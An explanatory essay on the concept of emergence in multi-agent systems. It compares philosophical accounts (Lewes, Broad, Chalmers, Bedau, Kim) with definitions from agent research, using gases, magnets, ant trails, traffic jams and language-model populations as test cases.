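# Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems: Definitions, Types, and Differences from Physics and Complexity Science

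## What does it mean to call a group's behaviour emergent?

A property or behaviour is emergent if a whole has it but its parts do not have it on their own. Philosophers, physicists, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what "emergence" means. People who build or study groups of interacting agents usually use the word for a pattern across the group that no member planned, such as the shape of a flock.

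An agent is an entity that senses part of its surroundings and chooses its own actions by rules, learning or reasoning. Examples include an ant, a driver, a warehouse robot and a program that runs on a language model. A multi-agent system consists of several agents interacting in a shared environment, whether in simulation, in robots or purely in software. The term comes from computing, but researchers model ant colonies and road traffic in the same way. Typically, no agent sees the whole system or is in charge of it.

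Such a system can be described at two levels. The micro-level description covers individual parts, such as the position and speed of each car and how each driver reacts to the car in front. The macro-level description covers properties of the whole, such as the number of cars per kilometre or the presence of a jam. Micro-level rules are mostly local, because an agent can react only to what it senses or remembers, while macro-level patterns are global and can link agents that never come near one another. Definitions of emergence differ over which relation between the two descriptions makes a behaviour emergent.

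### Five test cases

A definition is easier to judge by the cases it covers than by its wording. Two of the five cases below, the gas and the magnet, contain no agents, but physicists can explain them in detail, so they provide a standard for judging explanations of ants, drivers and software.

A gas exerts pressure on the walls of its container, although no single molecule has a pressure. In the standard model, which NASA's *kinetic theory of gasses* presents for students, molecules move at random and transfer momentum to the walls when they hit them. The pressure is the resulting force divided by the area. The textbook publisher OpenStax explains that the molecules hit the walls so many times that we observe an average force.

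Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet. According to HyperPhysics, an online physics reference, an interaction between neighbouring atoms keeps these magnets parallel across regions up to a few millimetres wide, despite disturbance from heat. This long-range order abruptly disappears at the Curie temperature. Physicists track such changes with an order parameter, a macro-level quantity that is zero in the disordered phase and non-zero in the ordered one.

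Ants build trails with pheromone, a chemical that one ant leaves on the ground and others detect. In the model in *Walk this way* (Hartman, Ryan and Karamched, 2024), ants wander at random until one finds food. That ant heads straight back to the nest, marking the ground as it goes. Foragers that meet the mark tend to move to where it is stronger, so more of them reach the food and mark the way home. Marks that no ant renews evaporate. Real ants seem to respond only to pheromone very close to them. *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* (Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2012) reports that ants filmed exploring an empty arena turned towards the side with more pheromone, judging by roughly the centimetre in front of them. The size of the turn depended on the difference in pheromone between the two sides divided by the total on both sides. Perna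 and colleagues could not see the pheromone and estimated it from how many ants had already passed each spot, but simulated ants with this turning rule did form trails.

A traffic jam can form without an accident or roadworks. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, put between 10 and 40 cars of the same model on a flat circle 314 metres round and asked the drivers to aim for 30 km/h. With up to 25 cars, the traffic flowed. With 28 or more, clusters of slow cars formed. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars moved backwards round the circle at about 20 km/h, although every car in it was heading forwards. These figures come mostly from the second day. On the first day, the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not become more uneven as more cars were added.

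The newest case uses language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran populations of 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step they picked two agents at random and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. A match raised both agents' scores and a mismatch lowered them. Each agent could see a record of its own last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention a wider population. With all four models tested, the whole population settled on a single letter. The micro-level behaviour behind this was simple. In one test with two letters, an agent that had matched in its first interaction repeated the successful letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed switched 97.3% of the time.

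Who meets whom matters as much as how each agent behaves. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) recounts experiments in which people playing a similar game formed a common convention when anyone could meet anyone, but not when each player could meet only a few fixed neighbours. For language-model agents, *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) adds the depth of each agent's memory as a second condition. A micro-level description that lists the agents and their rules but omits the network is therefore incomplete, and failing to derive the convention from it would be weak evidence that the convention is emergent.

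The "emergent abilities" of a single language model, meaning skills that appear as developers make models larger, are a different use of the word.

### Resultants and emergents

The technical sense of "emergent" dates from 1875, when the English writer George Henry Lewes contrasted two ways in which causes combine, in the *Resultants and Emergents* passage of his *Problems of Life and Mind*. A resultant is the sum or difference of the forces at work. In his example, a planet's orbit combines its motion along a tangent with its motion towards the sun, and a student can calculate the result by drawing the diagonal between the two. With an emergent, nobody can find the separate contributions in the product. Water, for instance, is unlike the hydrogen and oxygen that form it. Similarly, adding heat to heat gives a measurable quantity of heat, but adding heat to various substances makes one expand,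 another melt and a third decompose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* notes that John Stuart Mill had drawn much the same distinction in 1843 without using the word.

Lewes combined two criteria for an emergent effect. We cannot trace how it came about, and its ingredients differ in kind, so they cannot be added on a common scale. The test cases show that these criteria are distinct. Gas pressure is a resultant by both, since similar molecules deliver pushes that simply add up. The order in a magnet is not the sum of what its atoms would do in isolation, yet the atoms are alike, as are the cars on the Nagoya circle and the 24 copies of a language model. If emergence required unlike ingredients, very little of what agent researchers study would qualify, though the ant trail might, since an ant and a chemical mark are different kinds of thing. The Internet Encyclopedia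 of Philosophy now includes bird flocks, termites and traffic jams among its examples of emergence, so this requirement has evidently fallen out of use.

The condition about tracing has lasted better, but it ties emergence to the state of knowledge. Lewes accepted this, writing that a formula might one day express how water forms, and that "till then we must regard the water as an emergent." From the late 1920s, quantum mechanics explained chemical bonding, and philosophers largely stopped claiming emergence in chemistry. By Lewes's test, water was no longer emergent, although nothing about water had changed. Anyone who wants emergence to be a property of systems, regardless of what science can explain, needs another definition.

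### The minimal definition

Textbooks usually avoid that problem by defining an emergent property as a property of the whole that none of its parts has. This definition is easy to apply, and all five cases meet it. No molecule has a pressure, and no atom has long-range order. A single ant is not a trail, a single car is not a jam, and a single agent cannot have a shared convention.

This definition is too broad. A clock tells the time and none of its gears or springs does, so its timekeeping counts as emergent, even though a clockmaker designed it and can explain it gear by gear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses weight, which is an even more awkward example. A whole weighs exactly as much as its parts together, but no part has that total weight, so a plain sum counts as emergent. Requiring a property of a kind that the parts cannot have at all would exclude weight, since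 every gear weighs something, but would still include the clock's timekeeping.

An older definition, "the creation of new properties", has the same weakness. Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt (1997), in *Explaining Emergence*, take it from the biologist C. Lloyd Morgan and point out that, read most broadly, it makes every new property emergent every time it appears. They add that very few scholars want to use the word that broadly.

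The minimal definition also applies regardless of how the whole got its property. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), populations of five newer models matched in every one of their first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. The agents had hardly any time to influence one another. They agreed because they started with the same habit. When each agent received the list in its own random order, the populations still reached agreement, but only after 75 to 129 interactions. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so their result is better evidence that interaction helped produce the agreement. The minimal definition groups all these conventions together, but most people who study agents would want to separate agreement that the agents reached from agreement they started with.

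Broad definitions have defenders, including the philosopher Mario Bunge. He calls a property emergent if it belongs to a system but to none of its parts, and holds that science can explain such properties by the parts and their organisation. This definition keeps the word free of mystery and captures something true about wholes. But under it, we learn no more about a jam by calling it emergent than we would about the clock.

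### What stricter definitions add

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes the general idea of emergence as dependence combined with autonomy, meaning that a macro-level property depends on the parts but is in some respect independent of them. Stricter definitions try to specify that respect. The main candidates are novelty, irreducibility, unpredictability, surprise and feedback from the whole to its parts, which philosophers call downward causation. These do not always occur together, though writers often list several as if they did.

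Adding novelty to the minimal definition of emergence does not improve it. If "novel" means that the parts lack the property, it repeats the minimal definition. If it means that the property has never existed before, then the first object ever to have a certain mass had an emergent mass.

Irreducibility and unpredictability are easy to confuse because both describe a failure to get from the parts to the whole. But a system that consists of nothing beyond its parts and follows deterministic laws can still be unpredictable, because tiny differences at the start have large consequences later. A property can also be predictable without being reducible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who denies that a gas's heat is identical to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but who accepts a law linking the two. That person could predict the heat from the molecules while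 holding that it is something further. Philosophers call a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the micro-level facts even in principle, and weakly emergent, in one influential sense, if it can be derived from those facts only by simulation.

Unpredictability also depends on what one is trying to predict. Perna and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Argentine ants, given a bridge with two branches to the same food, at first used both about equally and then settled on one. An observer who knows this can predict that the colony will settle on a branch, but not which one. On the Nagoya circle, an observer could confidently predict that 34 cars would jam, but in the sessions with 28 to 30 cars, Tadaki and colleagues found both smooth and jammed flow at the same density. A definition that requires unpredictability has to specify whether it means the kind of pattern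 or its details, because the jam and the trail meet the requirement only if it applies to the details.

Whether a group's behaviour is surprising depends on what the observer already knows. A traffic jam that would puzzle someone who had never seen a road does not surprise a commuter. When Ashery and colleagues tested agents with two letters, agents with no history showed no preference between them, yet the populations went on to favour one. This collective bias came from how agents responded to particular mixtures of past successes and failures, which became visible by an agent's third interaction. Someone who had measured those responses beforehand might have expected the bias, but it would have been just as strong.

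The remaining condition is feedback, which the computer scientist Jochen Fromm treats as indispensable in *Ten Questions about Emergence* (2005), while doubting that a definition needs novelty, surprise or an observer. Requiring feedback divides the test cases more sharply than the minimal definition does. The trail guides the ants that renew it, the jam forces arriving cars to brake and so lengthen it, and a spreading convention makes further matches on the same letter more likely. Something similar happens in the magnet, where each atom's neighbours keep it aligned. But the pressure of a gas in a rigid container doesn't guide its molecules, and the time on a clock's face doesn't affect how its gears turn.

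However, this kind of feedback does not make the whole irreducible to its parts. A flock may change a bird's course, but only through the combined effect of the other birds. Likewise, an ant that joins a trail is responding to pheromone about a centimetre away, and the rest of the trail affects the ant only through that pheromone.

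## What separates weak from strong emergence?

Feedback like that in an ant trail does not make a pattern strongly emergent, because the pattern may still be deducible from what the parts do. "Strong" and "weak" emergence each have several definitions, and some cases qualify under one definition but not another.

### Not deducible, even in theory

The classic account comes from the philosopher C. D. Broad, who asked in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925) how far the differences between kinds of material object, such as living and lifeless ones, are irreducible. Vitalists explained life by a special substance that ordinary matter lacks. Mechanists held that there is only one kind of material, and that each particle of it obeys one elementary law however complex the collection it belongs to (*The Mind and its Place in Nature*, 1925). Christen and Franklin, in *The Concept of Emergence in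 Complexity Science*, describe Broad's emergentism as a compromise that rejected the special substance but kept the idea that some wholes have properties of their own.

*Emergence in Agent based Computational Social Science* (Dessalles, Ferber and Phan, 2008) quotes Broad's definition, which concerns wholes made of constituents A, B and C in a relation R. The characteristic properties that all such wholes share are emergent if nobody could deduce them, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other wholes. Broad's example, quoted in *Emergence’s Collapse Problem*, was common salt. He held that someone who knew everything about sodium, chlorine and their other compounds, such as sodium sulphate and silver chloride, still could not deduce the properties of salt.

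For Lewes, water would stop being emergent once somebody found the formula. Broad's definition requires that a property can't be deduced "even in theory", so a successful explanation of salt would show that Broad was wrong to call it emergent in the first place. Such mistakes have been common. Emmeche and colleagues recall that in the 1830s the physiologist Johannes Müller thought nobody would ever measure the speed of a nervous impulse, but Hermann von Helmholtz later measured it at 30 metres per second. Müller's claim was about measurement rather than deduction, but his error is a reason to distrust any claim that something can never be done because nobody has done it yet.

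David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, defines strong emergence in nearly the same words as Broad. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths in the low-level domain. Unlike Broad, Chalmers includes among those low-level truths how the parts are actually arranged in the whole. Even if the laws governing molecules do not follow from the laws governing atoms, someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could plausibly still work out where all the molecules were. Chemistry could then be emergent by Broad's test without being strongly emergent by Chalmers's.

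Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and he gives two well-known arguments. A colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not deduce what it is like to see red, and a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically coherent. If both arguments are right, the physical facts do not entail the facts about experience. Chalmers still expects two people with identical brain states to have identical experiences. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience, meaning that there can be no macro-level difference without a micro-level difference. Macro-level facts usually follow logically from micro-level ones, but Chalmers believes that for consciousness an additional law of nature links the two.

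None of the five test cases is a candidate for strong emergence. Chalmers argues that an ideal reasoner who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything in chemistry, biology and economics. Such a reasoner could presumably also deduce how traffic and ant colonies behave.

Whether deduction is the right test is disputed. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, also recognises exactly two forms of emergence, but separates them by whether they fit a physicalist view of the world, which only weak emergence does. According to *Emergence’s Collapse Problem*, Wilson denies that a failure of deduction is distinctive of strong emergence. If Wilson is right, showing that nobody can deduce a property would not be enough to show that it is something over and above the physical.

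### Derivable only by simulation

Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles of the low-level domain. He accepts that this makes emergence depend on the observer, and in a 1990 text that he appended to the paper, he calls it "a psychological property". Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) offers a definition that does not vary with the observer. It defines a macro-level state as weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the system's micro-level rules and external conditions, "but only by simulation".

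To derive a system's macro-level state is to work it out from the rules, the initial state of every part, anything that enters or leaves the system and, if the rules involve chance, the outcome of each chance event. Together, these facts fully determine the macro-level state. Simulation means applying the rules to all the parts, then applying them again to the result, and so on up to the moment of interest, so the work grows in proportion to how far ahead one wants to look. A shortcut is a derivation that skips the steps in between, like the formulas that give a planet's position next year without tracking it day by day.

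Bedau's main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an unlimited grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* also describes a simpler rule, Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive and no cell ever dies. Under this rule, a single living cell grows into a square that is 2t + 1 cells wide after t steps. We can therefore calculate that the square is 2,207 cells wide at step 1,103 without working through the first 1,102 steps.

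The R pentomino is a connected pattern of five living cells. Under Conway's rule, it expands irregularly, scattering debris and gliders, which are five-cell patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. The growth stops after 1,103 steps, leaving still and blinking patterns in an area of 51 by 109 cells. The end of the growth is therefore weakly emergent, even though the rule is deterministic and fits in one sentence.

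The two definitions of "weak" classify gliders differently. For Chalmers, gliders are a standard example of weak emergence, because nobody would expect them from the rule. By Bedau's definition, the motion of a glider on an otherwise empty grid is not weakly emergent, because there is a shortcut for predicting it. The glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so after 4n steps it has moved n cells. Whether a glider will appear in a random pattern is harder to predict. One of the random starting patterns that Bedau shows was producing a glider by step 26, and another had produced none by step 115. An observer could not have told which was which from anything obvious in the starting patterns.

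Bedau places weak emergence between two other kinds. The broader kind is nominal emergence, in which the whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have. A circle's shape is nominally emergent because its points have no shape, though anyone who knows that the points are all equally far from a centre can derive it at once. The narrower kind is strong emergence, which for Bedau requires both supervenience and causal powers that do not reduce to those of the parts. Chalmers's version differs slightly, since an experience that nobody could deduce from the brain, but that had no effect on anything, would be strongly emergent for him and not for Bedau.

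Bedau's definition sorts the test cases better than the minimal one did. The pressure of a gas and the time on a clock are only nominally emergent. For the gas, a formula for the average force replaces the individual collisions. Bedau names traffic jams as plausible cases of weak emergence, and the ant trail looks similar. Whether the magnet is weakly emergent depends on how much of its order physicists can calculate without following the atoms. The definition also separates two kinds of agreement among language-model agents that the minimal definition grouped together. Predicting agreement that the agents started with takes one line of reasoning, but there is no obvious shortcut for predicting agreement that they reached by interacting.

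The definition is still broad. Bedau concedes that a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent from its molecules, and he accepts weak emergence as the rule rather than the exception. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* objects that the definition also admits macro-level randomness. A patch of cells that flickers without any order may be impossible to derive except by simulation, yet few people would call the flicker an emergent pattern. The paper therefore also requires the macro-level states to be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full list can capture them.

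### Does "only" mean that no shortcut exists?

Dessalles and colleagues think the need for simulation may be temporary. Someone might run a model, see a surprising pattern and later find a formula that explains it. The weakly emergent phenomenon would then become, in their words, "a simple nominal emergent one." If so, Bedau's definition would have the same defect as Lewes's, because emergence would again depend on what people know.

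Bedau anticipated this, holding that weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. A new Newton who discovered a shortcut would change only which properties we *think* are weakly emergent. The speed of calculation doesn't matter either. An imaginary supercalculator might run the R pentomino in an instant, but it would still go through all 1,103 steps.

This answers the objection logically, but it makes weak emergence very hard to establish in practice, because calling something weakly emergent now means claiming that no shortcut exists anywhere. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof for the R pentomino. Formal results limit what any general method could do for the Game of Life, but they do not rule out a shortcut for one particular pattern. He relies instead on empirical support, which in practice means that people have looked for shortcuts and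 failed to find them. That is decent evidence for a famous pattern that many mathematicians have studied, but much weaker evidence for a model of agents that one team built last year and nobody has tried to analyse.

Laws learned from observation do not count as shortcuts either. In a variant of Conway's rule that Bedau calls 3-3 Life, cells survive only with exactly three living neighbours, and every starting pattern soon collapses into a few still and blinking remnants. Anyone who knows this can predict that a new pattern will not grow forever. Bedau still counts the outcome as weakly emergent because the law comes from observation and is not derived from the rule. A driver's knowledge from experience that the ring road jams at a certain density is not a shortcut for the same reason. Weak emergence is therefore compatible with reliable prediction. Bedau also allows for degrees of it, since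 some properties are easier than others to derive without simulation.

*Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau, 2008) later restated the definition, moving the emphasis from derivation to explanation. A weakly emergent property has an explanation that nobody can compress. Giving that explanation means following local causes and effects from part to part as they unfold, which Bedau calls "crawling the causal web". This makes it clearer why the definition applies to real ants as well as to computer models, because the causal web exists whether or not anyone simulates it. It does less to address the worry about undiscovered shortcuts, because "incompressible" still means that no shorter explanation exists, and the usual evidence for that is still that nobody has found one.

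### If the parts do all the work, what can the whole cause?

People say that a traffic jam makes drivers late and that a convention makes newcomers conform. These are claims of downward causation, from the whole to its parts. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued against downward causation. His exclusion argument, applied to a traffic jam, runs as follows.

1. The jam supervenes on the cars and drivers. It could not be different unless something about them were different.
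2. Suppose that the jam causes a particular driver to brake.
3. That braking already has a sufficient micro-level cause. The car in front slowed down, and the driver reacted.
4. A full and sufficient cause of an event "appears to exclude other independent purported causes", in Kim's 1989 wording, which *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes. The exception is overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a victim at once and either would have killed. The jam and the cars are not like two bullets.
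5. The micro-level cause is the more fundamental of the two, so it is the one to keep. The jam did not cause the braking.

The argument is not specific to jams. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Block (2003) considers whether the argument would make all causation above the level of fundamental physics an illusion. The driver in step 3 is also a large collection of molecules, so anyone who uses the argument against the jam needs a reason why it does not apply to the driver.

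One way out is to deny step 3 and say that micro-level causes are sometimes insufficient, which is what strong emergence with causal powers amounts to. Chalmers finds nothing incoherent in this. It would require laws that take effect only when parts form certain large-scale configurations, and the ordinary micro-level laws would not fully describe what the parts do. He knows of no compelling example, though he thinks quantum measurement, on some interpretations, is the most likely candidate. *Levels, Emergence, and Three Versions of Downward Causation* (2000) judges that the strong version conflicts with contemporary science and that a weak version is physically acceptable. Bedau calls strong downward causation "uncomfortably like magic" and adds that its defenders kept citing the same few papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, which were then about 25 years old. His complaint about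 the evidence is fair, but it does not show that strong emergence is impossible.

Bedau himself keeps step 3 but denies that the jam is an independent cause in the sense of step 4. The jam is nothing more than the cars interacting over time, so the jam and the cars do not compete to cause the braking, and no micro-level law has to be violated. We often speak harmlessly of macro-level causes with micro-level effects, as when we say that a wave knocks a sandcastle down and so dislodges a particular grain of sand.

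Another objection is that downward causation is circular, because the pattern would alter the conditions that produce it. Bedau answers that a pattern cannot change the conditions from which it arose, but it can change the conditions for its own survival a moment later. In the Game of Life, a "glider gun" is a pattern that sends out gliders at regular intervals. One such gun fires every 46 steps, so a certain cell in the line of fire is repeatedly alive for 4 steps and dead for 42. The gun forms before the cell's rhythm begins. A traffic jam's effect on the cars that join it also unfolds over time.

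This removes the circularity and the worry that macro-level causes would break micro-level laws, but it is less clear whether the jam has any causal role of its own. If the jam is just the cars, the cars cause everything it causes, and Kim could accept that. Bedau acknowledges this difficulty in a note, where he grants that macro-level causation would be spurious if macro-level explanations were merely convenient for us.

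He therefore needs a further argument, which he bases on what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose a transit strike puts so many cars on the road that traffic jams and a whole office arrives late. One could explain this by tracing how each car came to block the next. But those individual histories leave out that everyone would still have been late with different cars in different places, because the density would still have been above the critical level. By contrast, an irregular mess of cells that happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders has no such explanation. If a few cells were different, the gliders might never appear, whereas any working glider gun would have produced them.

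This part of the reply works as an account of explanation, since it shows why a traffic engineer who knew every car's history would still want to know the density. Whether it also shows that the jam causes anything depends on what a cause is. If a cause is whatever makes a difference to the outcome, the density is a cause, unlike the colour of the third car. If a cause must have some effect of its own, beyond the effects of the parts, the jam is not a cause, and Bedau's definition does not imply that it is.

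### What complexity researchers mean by the word

Christen and Franklin put some of these questions to people at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre in New Mexico. They emailed 32 questions about emergence, prediction, reduction and causation to students at its 2002 summer school and to its researchers. Only 32 of 60 students and 6 of 50 researchers replied. Christen and Franklin had not tested whether people understood the questions, and they call the survey non-representative.

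Most of the students (93%) thought the concept important for the science of complexity, although 15% thought "emergence" was a buzzword to avoid. They split almost evenly over whether emergent things are already reducible to the lower level, will be in time, or never will be. Three-quarters held that emergence requires downward causation, by which they seemed to mean feedback that results from how the parts are organised. Such feedback breaks no lower-level laws, and Kim's argument does not rule it out. More than 60% of each group counted both consciousness and cellular automata (grid models such as the Game of Life) as emergent. Chalmers uses consciousness as his example of strong emergence and cellular automata as his example of weak emergence without strong emergence.

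The figures for the six researchers are too unreliable to use. The reported 62% in favour of downward causation is impossible with six people, since four of six is 67%, and one person's answer moves any result by 17 points. The students' answers are more useful, though dated. Christen and Franklin conclude that most respondents saw no conflict between emergence and reduction, which fits the answers of two-thirds of the students. The remaining third, who thought that emergent things would never be reducible, were closer to Broad.

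### Agents whose rules are known

In a simulation, step 3 of Kim's argument is true by construction, because nothing but the programmer's rules, as applied by the computer, determines what happens next. A macro-level pattern in a simulated colony can therefore be at most weakly emergent from the program and its inputs. Some agent researchers do write of "strong emergence" in simulations, but they use the term differently. Jean-Pierre Müller applies it to groups whose members themselves observe the pattern, and Fromm applies it to the fourth type in his classification. Nobody wrote the rules for real ants and drivers, and Christen and Franklin describe the belief that sufficient lower-level rules exist as "reductionist faith". That belief is well supported, but a simulation that reproduces an ant trail shows only that such rules could be enough.

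The same is true of language-model agents, even though nobody fully understands how the models work. The definitions of strong emergence concern what follows from the micro-level facts, and a computer calculates each agent's reply from stored numbers, one operation at a time. Models often choose their words partly at random, but Bedau's definition allows for this by counting the outcomes of chance events among the given facts. Someone with the model, the instructions and a record of the random draws could in principle rerun a population and watch it settle on the same letter.

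Whether the convention is weakly emergent depends on what counts as the micro-level. Bedau notes that a property can be weakly emergent relative to one micro-level and not another, though he knew of this only as an abstract possibility. Language-model agents may be a real example. With two letters and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only a limited number of histories. A researcher could run the model on each history, tabulate how likely each reply is, and then simulate the population from the table without running the model again. The table is an enormous shortcut relative to the billions of operations inside the model, but at the level of the agents, the researcher still has to simulate the meetings one by one unless someone finds a formula for the population as a whole.

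## How do agent researchers define emergence?

Every macro-level pattern in a simulation can be deduced in principle, so agent researchers use other criteria to decide which patterns are emergent. Two of the definitions below depend on what an observer can work out or describe, a third depends on what the agents notice, and a fourth compares what agents do together with what they would do alone.

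### A link that surprises an informed observer

In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test for emergence in artificial life, a field whose researchers build lifelike systems in software, robots and other media. They complained that colleagues called almost anything unexpected "emergent" and sometimes stopped looking for the cause. By contrast, a programmer whose accounting software did something unexpected would debug it.

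They modelled their test on Alan Turing's, which replaces the question of what intelligence is with a practical trial of whether a person can tell a machine from a human in conversation. A system displays emergence if it meets three conditions:

1. **Design.** A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1.
2. **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole running system in a different language, L2.
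3. **Surprise.** The causal link between the interactions in L1 and the behaviour in L2 is not obvious to that observer.

Their flocking example is Craig Reynolds's 1987 simulation of birds. In L1, each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, turns towards the average heading of those nearby, and moves towards their average position. In L2, an observer describes a flock that parts smoothly around an obstacle and rejoins on the other side. No rule covers parting or rejoining, so the first two conditions hold, and in 1987 the third did too. The rules had not changed by 1999, but computer animators used the technique so widely that, according to Ronald and colleagues, it arguably no longer met the third condition.

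Passing the test depends on how hard the observer has to work to connect the two descriptions, not on a moment's surprise. Luc Steels built a robot that avoids obstacles and seeks walls, and as a result travels along walls at a steady distance. He called the wall-following emergent because neither behaviour senses or uses that distance. Ronald and colleagues disagreed, since anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily deduce the result. They did accept Langton's ant as emergent. This simulated ant moves on a grid of black and white cells. On a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right, and on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. Within tens of thousands of moves, it begins to build a regular "highway" that extends indefinitely. There is only one ant, so the test does not require a group.

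The test's main weakness is that two people who know the same rules and watch the same run can reach opposite verdicts. The result depends on how well a particular person reasons, whereas Lewes's definition depended on what science as a whole could explain. Ronald and colleagues accept this, and suggest that observers might write down their expectations before the run. That would stop people from falsely claiming afterwards that they had or hadn't been surprised, but the verdict would still depend partly on the observer. The test also excludes real ants and drivers, because nobody designed them.

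### A pattern that shortens the description

In *Detection and emergence*, Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997) also bring in an observer, but replace surprise with a quantity that can in principle be calculated. Their observer has detectors, which are devices that give a yes-or-no output for an input. A detector can be a circuit in the eye that responds to edges, a grammar that recognises sentences, or a scientific law that picks out elliptical orbits. The observer also has tools for describing what the detectors find. The relative complexity of a system S, written C(S | D, T), is roughly the length of the shortest description of S that the observer can give with detectors D and tools T.

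When another detector, Dₖ, becomes active, the observer has one more thing to report, so the description should get longer. Emergence occurs when it gets shorter instead:

C(S | D₁, …, Dₖ, T) at time t + Δt < C(S | D₁, …, Dₖ₋₁, T) at time t

This can happen because the new detector makes other reports redundant. Someone who has recognised a spoken word no longer needs to list its sounds.

Suppose an observer wants to report the latest choice of each of 24 agents in the language-model population, with ten letters available. Listing the choices takes about 3.3 bits per letter (the base-2 logarithm of 10), or 80 bits in all. If the observer has a detector for unanimity that takes 5 bits to name, and it activates, "Unanimous, on F" can replace the whole list and takes about 8 bits. If one agent held out, a detector for "all but one" would need roughly 8 more bits to identify the agent and its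 letter, still far fewer than the list. Dessalles and colleagues later defined the size of the emergence as the expected complexity minus the observed complexity, which is about 71 bits in the unanimous case.

The same scheme applies when a system stops behaving as a scientific model predicts. The observer then has to list the data instead, which makes the description longer. A new model that fits the data shortens the description again. Bonabeau and Dessalles treat the new model as a detector that has just become active, and therefore as a case of emergence.

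A pattern can therefore emerge without any change in the system. Pedestrians in a European city cannot see that its layout is fractal, with similar structure at several scales, but a satellite photograph shows it. Bonabeau and Dessalles accept that "emergence does not lie in the system itself." For the same reason, their definition does not reliably distinguish agreement that agents reached by interacting from agreement they started with. An observer who acquires the unanimity detector late gets the same shorter description in both cases.

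It is hard to decide how many bits a detector should add to a description. If detectors added none, an observer could build one that responds to a single random arrangement of dots, and that arrangement would then count as emergent. Bonabeau and Dessalles say that a detector's complexity should be counted, but concede that it is not always easy to quantify. Dessalles and colleagues give the example of a picture of black and white patches in which a viewer suddenly recognises a Dalmatian. The description becomes shorter because the dog's shape is familiar and so takes few bits to specify. A viewer who had never seen a dog would have to describe the whole outline and might save no bits. The 5 bits in the example above were an assumption. With an 80-bit list and complete agreement, the exact figure hardly matters, but for a faint pattern it could determine whether anything has emerged.

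### Agents that notice the pattern

Jean-Pierre Müller's 2004 definition, as Dessalles and colleagues present it, keeps the two languages but drops surprise. It requires instead that descriptions in L2 cannot be composed out of descriptions in L1. Emergence is then weak in Müller's sense if only an observer outside the system identifies the pattern, and strong in Müller's sense if the agents do. Three conditions make it strong:

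- The agents can observe a phenomenon in the system they belong to, and can observe enough of it to recognise it as a global one.
- They describe it in a different language from the one that describes the underlying process.
- Identifying it changes their behaviour.

Traffic shows the difference. When drivers respond only to the car in front, the jam is weak in Müller's sense, even though it affects every driver in it. If a traffic service reports a jam at the next junction and some drivers turn off early, they are acting on a description of the whole, using a concept, "jam", that isn't needed to describe gaps and braking. According to Dessalles and colleagues, such reports often reduce jams, because drivers no longer respond only to their immediate surroundings. Recognising a pattern can therefore help to break it up, but recognising a convention would usually reinforce it, since an agent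 that knows which letter most others use has a reason to use it too.

By Müller's definitions, the same kind of pattern can be weakly emergent in one population and strongly emergent in another. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents of two colours live on a checkerboard, and each stays where it is even if up to 62.5% of its neighbours are the other colour. A slight disturbance to a mixed board can still set off moves that end in single-colour districts. This segregation is weakly emergent because no agent has any notion of a district. Dessalles and colleagues imagine agents that see themselves as members of a colour community, believe that newcomers must live among their own colour, and face a penalty if they do not. Districts form again, but the segregation is now strongly emergent because the agents' idea of the community helps to produce it.

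The sociologist Nigel Gilbert and the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi use "immergence" for the process by which a structure that agents have produced then reshapes their behaviour. Gilbert's related term, "second-order emergence", covers the case in which agents recognise such a structure and respond to it, so that their recognition helps produce the society's next state. An ant colony has only first-order emergence, because an ant follows pheromone without recognising a trail.

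Dessalles and colleagues hold that once agents share an idea of the jam or the community, its effects on them cannot be directly reduced to micro-level causes. Deguet, Magnin and Demazeau had already argued against such claims for artificial systems in *Emergence and Software development Based on a Survey of Emergence Definitions* (2007). They reasoned that anything that has effects in a program must be somewhere in its algorithm, so it belongs to L1, even if it is a data structure that represents the whole group. Their argument is convincing for software, where a traffic report is just a message that one program sends and another reads. Emergence that is "strong" in Müller's sense is therefore not necessarily "strong" in the philosophers' sense.

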